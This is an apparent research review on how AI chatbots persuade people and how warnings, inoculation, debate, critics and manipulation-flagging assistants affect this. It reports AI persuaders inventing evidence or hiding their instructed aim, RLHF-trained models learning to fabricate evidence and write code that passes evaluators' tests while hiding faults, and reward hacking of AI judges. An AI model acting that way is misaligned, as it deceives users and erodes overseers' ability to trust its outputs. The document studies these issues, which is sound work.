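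The Conversation's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theory rabbit holes?* asked in 2024 what would happen to true beliefs if chatbots were so good at talking people out of false ones. Later experiments suggest that true beliefs are vulnerable too, because people responded to things that looked like evidence, and an AI could produce those for either side.

An AI that is told to win an argument and allowed to make things up will produce a dozen supporting claims whether or not its position is true. These claims, like agreement from a chatbot that always sides with the user, should hardly change a listener's mind, but they will if she mistakes them for an honest researcher's findings.

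The hopeful view is much better supported when the AI has to make accurate claims. True theories usually have more good evidence behind them than false ones, and the third conspiracy experiment found that truth had an advantage under this requirement. Even in conversations where the AI was willing to argue either side, it lowered belief by about three points more than it raised it. This advantage is small and leaves plenty of room for paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

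Evidence-based persuasion can also work when few facts are available. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about either the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments took place shortly after each event, when even investigators knew little. The researchers had instructed their chatbot to say when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion and to ask people to examine their own reasoning. It did so and still countered the theories. But people who used a less honest chatbot at that time would have had even fewer facts than usual to check its claims against.

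Stafford's prediction that lying will destroy trust depends on people finding out. Quiz takers trusted the AI less after they caught it arguing for an answer they knew was wrong. In the conspiracy experiments, where people mostly didn't catch it, the misleading AI increased their trust. Lies are also easier to expose in books than in conversations, because every reader sees the same text and one critic can alert them all. A chatbot can give each person a different false claim in private.

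Stafford is probably right that falsehoods do worse over time when people hear from several sources and can check what they were told. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments support him. But within a single conversation, people's protection depended mostly on whether the AI would mislead them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on the audience.

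## Do warnings and training help people resist?

Warnings help people resist persuasion. In experiments published in 2026, telling people that a chatbot was trying to change their minds, or might be, roughly halved its effect. Telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. Training can also make people harder to persuade, but researchers disagree about whether it makes them better at telling true from false. The experiments on AI warnings couldn't test this, because they used political issues with no agreed right answer.

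### Time to prepare objections

Forewarning means telling people that someone will try to persuade them. If they know the topic, they can think of objections before the persuader starts. Otherwise they can't prepare, but they can listen more critically.

Petty and Cacioppo (1977) told some students a few minutes ahead that they would hear a message against their own view. These students began arguing with the message before it started, and it persuaded them less. The researchers gave other students no warning but asked them to write down their thoughts on the topic beforehand, and they resisted too. So the warning seems to have worked mainly by prompting people to prepare. In an earlier experiment by Freedman and Sears, teenagers with ten minutes' notice of a talk against letting teenagers drive resisted it more than those with two minutes or none.

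People who open a chat window rarely get advance warning that it will try to persuade them, so they have to rely on listening critically. In a 1979 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo told some students that a recording arguing for a proposal was designed to persuade them. Among students the proposal would affect, those who were warned thought of more objections as they listened and agreed with it less than those who weren't. But the recording's arguments were strong, so the warning made these students resist a good case.

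Wood and Quinn's 2003 meta-analysis of research on forewarning found that warned people were generally less persuaded once they had heard the message. Before they heard it, however, a warning sometimes moved people towards the persuader's position, mainly on topics they cared little about. They may have shifted their views early to avoid looking gullible later.

### Practising on a weakened argument

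Inoculation helps people more than a warning does. It exposes them to a weakened form of an argument together with its refutation, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s. He thought that beliefs nobody had ever challenged, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal, might be the most vulnerable because their holders had never needed to defend them.

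According to McGuire, inoculation works in two steps. A person first notices that her belief is open to attack, which he called threat, and this motivates her to defend it. She then sees somebody refute an objection, which gives her an answer and shows her how to find others. For example, she might read a claim that frequent brushing damages the gums, then an explanation of why ordinary brushing doesn't.

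McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) compared this method with giving students more arguments for what they already believed. In a later session, most of the students read an attack on the belief. These are their average ratings on a 15-point scale:

| What students read | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refuted objections, then attack | 10.33 |

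The attack alone cost the belief about six points. Supporting arguments prevented 13% of that loss and refuted objections 62%.

The effect is smaller across the wider range of topics researchers have tested since. Banas and Rains (2010) pooled 54 tests and found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had read only supporting arguments by 0.22. Inoculation also protected people against arguments it hadn't covered, which matters with an AI persuader because nobody could refute in advance every claim it might make.

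But people who felt more threatened did not resist significantly more, which casts doubt on the first of McGuire's steps. Similarly, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* found that knowing more about persuasion explained why players got better at recognising misinformation, while feeling threatened did not.

Protection also wears off. Banas and Rains found that it held steady for about two weeks and then weakened. Players of the COVID-19 game trained over five days, but their improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. Reminders may help. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* cites a study of another game whose effects lasted up to 13 weeks when players had regular "booster shots".

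### Thinking that only other people are fooled

Training can help people resist a persuasive trick, though people can also learn about a trick without applying the lesson to themselves. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to tell adverts with real experts from adverts with fake ones, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. Afterwards, the students found adverts with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. In a second experiment, the training still had an effect days later, when students saw new adverts outside the laboratory.

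In the third experiment, students thought they were less vulnerable to deceptive adverts than other people were, and telling them that they were vulnerable had little effect. The most effective approach was to have them rate an advert first, and then point out that if they had found it at all convincing, a fake stockbroker had fooled them.

Komissarov (2026) similarly argues in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that telling students about AI's mistakes is a weak defence, and that they need to be fooled by one under a teacher's guidance. The advert experiments make this plausible, but he relies on informal observations from his own courses and acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea for AI.

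### Warning people about AI persuaders

A warning can work without such a lesson. In a September 2026 preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand reported two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI, some participants read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

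In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. In the second experiment, some people also learned which answer the AI had been told to argue for.

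| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in attitude change (points out of 100) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 political questions | General | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 political questions | General, plus the AI's direction | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Combining the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Warnings that also named the direction of the AI's persuasion were not significantly more effective. People can usually see which side an AI is arguing for after a message or two, so a general warning may have been enough. The ranges are wide, though, so naming the direction could still have a modest benefit.

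The 48% figure is also less certain than its range suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the 8.4 points they estimate people moved on average without a warning. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 16.3. Some of that movement may not have been persuasion, because people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, and no comparison group had a neutral chat. If some of the movement would have happened anyway, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

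A second preprint found a similar reduction with a much more detailed warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in their *Science* study. It behaved the same way with everyone, but participants saw different notices before and during the conversation:

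| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People in the last group learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for and how, and that it was not supposed to admit this. They said they argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they didn't escape persuasion by leaving early.

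The extra objections may explain why their attitudes changed less, as the older research on forewarning would predict. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about objections only after measuring attitudes, so people who hadn't been persuaded may just have remembered objecting more. The experiment also can't show which part of the notice worked. Learning that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim might have put people off as much as learning what the aim was.

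People who were warned still shifted by six points, though again there was no neutral chat for comparison. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, the AI also moved opposing voters who knew its aim. Listeners who expect persuasion can object to the claims they recognise as doubtful, but they still can't check the rest.

### Why an AI label doesn't help

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The label in the British experiment followed this approach, but it did not measurably help people resist persuasion, even though nearly 98% of those who saw it remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had calculated in advance the smallest difference they could detect, and could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

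One likely reason is that people already knew what the label disclosed. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had been talking to a chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Labels don't seem to help even when they tell people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some people that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told a third group nothing about the author. Only 31% of the third group guessed that it was an AI.

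The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Of the people told that an AI had written the messages, 94.6% believed it, yet their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. It rose one point less than that of people who thought the author was human, a difference that could be due to chance. The label also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the messages were.

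Some earlier studies did find a penalty for labeling arguments as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to how much it changes their minds. Someone may rate an essay lower because a machine wrote it and still end up agreeing with it.

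People can know that an adviser is a machine without knowing whether it has been instructed to promote a policy. An adviser with those instructions will recommend the policy whether it is good or bad, so the recommendation itself is not evidence for it, though the facts that come with it may be.

A label could even make people less careful if they would otherwise have mistaken the AI for a person. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who thought they were talking to another participant.

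### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Making people harder to persuade is useful only if they still accept what is true. Researchers' debate about this has centred on *Bad News*, a free online game that over a million people have played. Players try to build a following by spreading misinformation, and learn six techniques for doing so, including stirring up emotion, impersonating people through fake accounts and inventing conspiracies. The game is meant to help them recognise these techniques elsewhere.

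*Good News about Bad News* (Basol et al., 2020) reported that players rated misleading posts as 0.60 standard deviations less reliable after the game. But players who had become more suspicious of everything would also have given those posts lower ratings. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) therefore used signal detection methods to reanalyse five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any news false but no better at telling true from false, a shift from listener A towards listener B in the earlier example.

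The conclusions drawn from Basol and colleagues' data depend heavily on how the data are analyzed. In the reanalysis, players became more inclined to answer "false", by 0.47 standard deviations, but their ability to tell true from false improved by only 0.09, which could be chance.

Researchers who support inoculation have since responded with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

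This is a serious reply, because it uses the critics' own approach on far more data. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all the experiments came from the research group's own studies. If they share a flaw, such as fake posts that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them won't remove it. He is still somewhat more confident in inoculation than before, though he notes that an independent study in 2024 found it made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. An older, widely cited meta-analysis offers little help, because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raise serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

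A replication also casts doubt on one unusually good result. In a study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after people played *Bad News*. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve, and people did not become significantly more suspicious. Their sample could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the original study reported.

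Feedback may help a little. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment by Leder and colleagues in which people who only played the game became more suspicious but no better at discriminating. People who also did exercises with feedback on their answers improved by just 0.06 standard deviations.

People may also fail to use what they have learned unless prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that inoculated people are better at recognising manipulation techniques when researchers test them. The benefits were limited in a simulation closer to ordinary browsing. Recognising these techniques may help even less against AI persuaders, whose most effective approach in the large experiments was to offer many facts.

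The fake-expert training by Sagarin and colleagues had a better result, since students became less receptive to fake experts and more receptive to real ones. They had learned a specific difference between good and bad evidence that they could see in the advert itself. A reader can't tell that a statistic is invented just by looking at it.

### When the AI is right

The warnings about AI may have reduced persuasion without improving anyone's judgement. Orchinik and Rand tested contested questions on which both sides usually have reasonable arguments, so changing one's opinion less was neither right nor wrong. They found that people's general trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance, and suggest that the warning was at least somewhat targeted. But people could trust AI as much as before and still reject its good arguments or accept its bad ones.

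In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020), cited by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

The quiz by Liu and colleagues can be used to estimate what that would cost. Suppose a warning had halved Claude's influence in both directions. People would then have got about 76.3% of answers right instead of 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, and about 62.7% instead of 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Their d′ would have stayed at about 1.0. What the warning did to people's overall accuracy would depend on how often Claude was right:

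| How often Claude argues for the right answer | Correct without a warning | Correct with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.7% | 74.9% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 57.8% | 64.0% |

Such a warning would help people facing a persuader that usually misleads them, but hurt people using an assistant that is usually right. A proper test would have an AI argue for true claims with one group and false claims with another, and would warn half of each group.

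*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared honest and dishonest requests from AI. It tested a training game in which people play the part of a language model being trained, for example by predicting the next word or choosing the answer a reward system prefers. Afterwards, each of the 274 American participants encountered one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels while favouring some over others.

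Across the three tasks, people who played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI wanted than people who watched a video on the history of AI. For example, if half the video group had agreed, about 37% of the players would have. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two-thirds.

Players were less likely to agree in all three tasks, including the charity appeal, which looks like general scepticism. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity on average than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the dishonest AI ($43.18 against $60.82). If real, these differences would be a sign of better judgement, but they could easily be due to chance, because a typical group had fewer than 50 people and only some of them paid.

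### Seeing the same warning every day

All these AI experiments tested people once, soon after a warning or lesson. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a notice may lose its effect as people get used to it. Research on computer security gives some reason to expect this. Anderson and colleagues (2015) used brain scans and found that people's visual processing of a security warning dropped sharply the second time they saw it and kept falling after that. People might stop reading a paragraph about AI just as quickly if it appeared above every conversation.

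A warning that appears everywhere would also be less informative. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is true of any chatbot, so in daily use people would see it before recipes as well as political pitches, and learn that it usually makes no difference. Those who kept taking it seriously might discount good recipe advice too.

A notice that appears only when a chatbot has instructions to persuade should hold people's attention for longer, because it would mark the conversations that need extra care. But a campaign that wants to mislead people has an incentive to omit the notice or describe its aims vaguely, and people who rely on such notices might be less careful when they don't see one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should therefore be legally binding and open to audit.

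## Do opposing arguments and AI assistants help people judge?

Hearing from a second source can help people judge, mainly when it gives them something they can check. In most experiments, people who heard AI systems argue opposite sides judged more accurately than people who heard a single AI that was wrong half the time. But a single adviser that is usually right might help them more than a debate. Assistants that point out manipulation during a chat make people harder to steer, though researchers haven't tested whether people using them still accept good advice.

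### Why competition might bring out the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when someone can decide well using only information from people who want to influence her. In their model, persuaders can be vague or say nothing, but they can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they state.

Under that rule, a shrewd listener may need only one persuader. If a man selling a car has an inspection report and won't show it, she can assume the report is terrible. Sellers with mediocre reports then have a reason to show theirs, and in the end only those with the worst reports stay silent. This works only if she knows that the report exists and what the seller wants.

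Competition between opposing sides can protect an uninformed listener. Suppose a judge has to set compensation for a fire that did £60,000 of damage, and both sides have the receipts. If she is about to award £80,000, the defendant will show her receipts that prove it is too much. If she is about to award £40,000, the claimant will show her that it is too little. £60,000 is the only award that neither side can shift in its favour by showing her more receipts, so she reaches the right figure even if she is bad at spotting deception.

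Opposing arguments help only if, whenever the listener is heading for a wrong decision, somebody prefers the right one and can prove it. Two rival phone companies will expose each other's faults, but neither will tell a customer that her old phone is fine. The side that would benefit from the truth may not know it. And if the listener can't verify what she hears, as is usually the case in a chat with an AI, the side with the weaker case can make up evidence.

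In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people read arguments about issues such as limiting urban growth. A strong argument moved opinion when people read it alone, but strong arguments from opposite sides largely cancelled out. A weak argument had little effect, even when people read it twice. As in the research on comprehensive exams, though, "strong" meant that other participants had found the argument persuasive. When opposing arguments cancel out, people stay near their original view, which is a good result only if that view was right.

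The timing of opposing arguments also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the message they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. So a rebuttal that comes long after the original argument may not restore a balanced view.

### Two AI debaters or one adviser

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, whom they assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time without telling the judge when.

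In the early experiments, judges answered questions about short stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges picked the right answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate between people, and 74% of the time after questioning one human adviser. With AI debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate didn't help. The AI debaters quoted less useful evidence than people did, and about a third of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

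In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and software that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. They capped debates and sessions with one adviser at 900 words each, so debate had no advantage in length. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help. People who can read the stories score about 89%.

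They also varied how persuasive the AI was, this time using another AI as the judge. More persuasive single advisers made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. If people respond the same way, greater persuasive skill would be dangerous in a lone adviser but useful when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

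Those judges had no reason to care about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people had strong views. In the study, 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The AI model GPT-4o argued one side or both, citing sources.

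*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no quotation tool. The table shows people's accuracy before and after they heard from the AI. Guessing would score 50%.

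| Experiment | One AI adviser | Two opposing AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The COVID-19 results are encouraging because debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among sceptics and among people with mainstream beliefs. The single adviser raised accuracy by five points among the sceptics but lowered it by more than seven in the mainstream group, so debate had a clear advantage only in the mainstream group.

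The newest result is less certain than its title suggests. The people who read a debate happened to start with accuracy well below 50%, so they might have improved somewhat just by answering again. They finished nine percentage points above the people with one adviser, but each group had only 80 to 90 people, so the gap could be due to chance. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is a more reliable estimate of the benefit.

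People had some idea of when a debate had helped them. Among those who said afterwards that they were at least 85% sure, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of people were that sure. Combining judgements also helped. When Carro and colleagues counted votes within small groups, giving confident members more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the members discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further.

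### An adviser who is usually right

These comparisons depend on the single adviser being wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the effects of correct and wrong advice separately. Correct advice raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, and wrong advice lowered it from 61% to 37%. Half the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI argued against it.

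On these figures, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would leave people as accurate as a debate did. One who was right 90% of the time would leave them at about 79%, nine points better than the debate. People might also trust such an adviser more once they learned its record. Debate is most useful when there is a serious chance that the adviser is wrong or working for someone else. If an AI is usually reliable, having a second one argue the opposite may just expose people to a skilled argument for a false claim.

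But the single adviser mostly changed how often people agreed with it, and hardly improved their ability to tell true from false. Calculated the same way as for the quiz with Claude, d′ was about 0.6 before the conversation and 0.7 after. Debate helped more because people could compare two advisers. It raised d′ from about 0.7 to 1.05, assuming that people judged true and false claims equally well.

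### When debate fails

Khan and colleagues say that their result holds only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell. This may be why debate helped people less with science and technology, although the experiments differed in other ways too. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which short debates didn't help people answer the story questions.

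The false side may also be easier to argue. A debater can say in one sentence that a drug doubled heart attacks in one hospital, but the opponent needs a paragraph to explain that this meant two cases instead of one, in patients who were already ill. If both sides have the same word limit, the honest debater can run out of words. Debate researchers also worry about "obfuscated arguments", which are long chains of reasoning containing a mistake that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find.

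*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in experiments with AI judges. When its opponent had offered a flawed solution, an AI that knew the right one was slow to learn how to convince the judge of it. AIs learned much more easily to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. In the story debates, human judges who got the answer wrong had usually heard a weak argument for the right answer.

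Speaking order also matters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that the debater who spoke second had an advantage. Most researchers now avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time, but someone who asks one chatbot for a case and another for the rebuttal isn't protected from it.

A critic also doesn't help a judge who doesn't check its claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a strong AI with a weaker AI judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. The strong AI proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so this is a fairer test of a single adviser.

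The critic helped in three pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from endorsing wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer less often after a critique, and treated the criticism as an opinion to report. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. If people respond similarly, a listener could get much of the benefit of a debate by asking a second AI for its best objection, as long as she then checks that objection herself.

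### Assistants that flag manipulation

An assistant could also comment on how a chatbot is arguing, without taking a side. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog in the user's browser that looks for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favouring a brand and slipping in things the user didn't ask for. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them at set points. Some people learned about the tactics beforehand, and others got an alert whenever the assistant detected one. In each group, the assistant asked some people to write a response and others only to reflect.

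Participants rarely reported noticing the manipulation. Overall, 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the typical participant in every group flagged none. Yet alerts that required no written response reduced the share of manipulative recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Alerts that required a written response reduced it to 63.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no clear effect.

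People also seemed able to notice a tactic without resisting it. They flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or experiences more often than any other kind, at 14%, but still followed 73% of the associated recommendations. Some people who saw an alert may not have flagged the message because the assistant already had, but people who saw alerts weren't significantly more likely to say afterwards that they had noticed manipulation either. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

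Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, an assistant called DISARM labelled the manipulative messages, named the tactic and its possible aim, and highlighted the wording. The beliefs of people who saw these labels moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than the beliefs of those who saw none. In interviews about an early version, one participant said she had felt pushed without knowing how, and the labels made it clearer. People rarely opened a side panel that listed everything the assistant had detected.

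The 78% reduction is larger than the roughly 50% reduction that simple warnings produced in other experiments. But DISARM also interrupted the conversation with a compulsory notice, and the comparison group got no warning, so the notice alone might have caused much of the reduction.

Neither experiment shows whether people's judgement improved, and nor do the tests of warnings. The chatbots in both experiments were designed to manipulate people, so resisting them was nearly always right. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI in general, but neither team tested its assistant with people talking to an honest chatbot.

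### Who checks the assistant?

A listener who uses an assistant to detect a chatbot's manipulation has to trust a second machine, and its mistakes can mislead her too. Suppose the assistant flags 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, it will raise 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten will be wrong. A user who believes every alert will reject many honest messages, but if she learns to ignore the alerts, she will lose the protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a live fact-checking aid helped people tell true from false, but led them away from accurate information when it made mistakes.

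AI assistants can also miss persuasive tactics. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) tested how well several AI models identify persuasive tricks in text. The models easily spotted appeals to fear or authority but were very poor at spotting red herrings, which distract the reader with something irrelevant. Newer models may do better. But an AI persuader that relies on many plausible facts, the most effective approach in the large experiments, may use no trick for a detector to find. A user who sees no alert may then wrongly conclude that the argument is sound.

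A third AI could check the second, but the listener would have to trust that one as well. She can reduce this problem by choosing an assistant from a different supplier, so that whoever controls the persuader doesn't also control the assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their assistant on a model that anyone can download, partly so that it could run independently. An independent assistant can still make mistakes, though, and separate models may make the same errors if they were trained on similar text.

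The regress stops when the listener reaches something she can check for herself. In Milgrom and Roberts' model, the judge trusts neither side and relies only on evidence she can verify. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations with an AI. A person accepts a claim only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were 20% and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass three of them less than 1% of the time. But the AI's answers can influence what the person asks next and lead her towards checks that the claim will pass, so the limit has to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation. Ordinary listeners have no check this reliable for many political and medical claims.

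Relying on an assistant may not teach people to judge claims without one either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to judge it themselves.

### When people approve wrong answers

Some people judge AI systems for a living, and their mistakes can affect what those systems learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of an AI's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and train the AI to give answers that this model rates highly. If people approve answers that merely look right, the AI may learn to produce more of them.

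Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the reading answers in three minutes each. Ten students who could program had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They all earned more for correct judgements. After RLHF, the AI was hardly any more accurate, but the evaluators approved its answers more often. These are the shares of wrong answers that they approved:

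| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with rewards based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with rewards based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading questions, the AI had learned to select or invent evidence to support its answers. Its programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write, which hid the remaining faults.

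Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the training may explain much of this result. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that the AI usually couldn't have worked out the right answer, and the model that scored its answers never saw the passages. With both problems, the AI could learn little except how to sound convincing. When the three researchers corrected them in one of the reading experiments, training made the AI more accurate. Wen and colleagues replied that developers often shorten texts to save computing power, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

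The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes AI misleading. It casts less doubt on the findings about the evaluators' mistakes, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. Those evaluators had the passage and money at stake, yet they still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task. However, they had only three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words.

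Giving evaluators more time is expensive, so researchers have tried giving them critiques of the work they are judging. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. Some of the critiques described problems that didn't exist, so the evaluators had to check the critiques as well as the work.

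## What should you believe when you cannot answer an argument?

You don't always have to change your mind when you can't answer an argument. How much you should change your view depends on how often an argument for something false would also have stumped you. If the persuader is skilled and you know little about the subject, that may happen so often that you should hardly change your view at all. But refusing to change your view preserves false beliefs as well as true ones, and philosophers disagree about when people are entitled to do it.

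### The case for giving way

Suppose you have spent some time on an argument against something you believe and can't find a flaw in it. A natural principle is that you should become less confident in your belief, because anything else looks like stubbornness.

The principle has some support from probability theory. If a valid argument has three premises and you think each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%, so the conclusion must be at least 70% likely. If you give the conclusion only 20%, your opinions are inconsistent.

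But you can resolve the inconsistency either by raising your confidence in the conclusion or by lowering your confidence in the premises. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. To cross a room, you must first get halfway, then cover half of the remaining distance, then half of what is left after that, and so on forever. Nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, he concluded, so nobody can cross a room. The usual modern answer relies on mathematics developed more than two thousand years later. People who couldn't answer Zeno before then were still right to think that they could cross a room, and that one of his premises must be false even if they couldn't say which.

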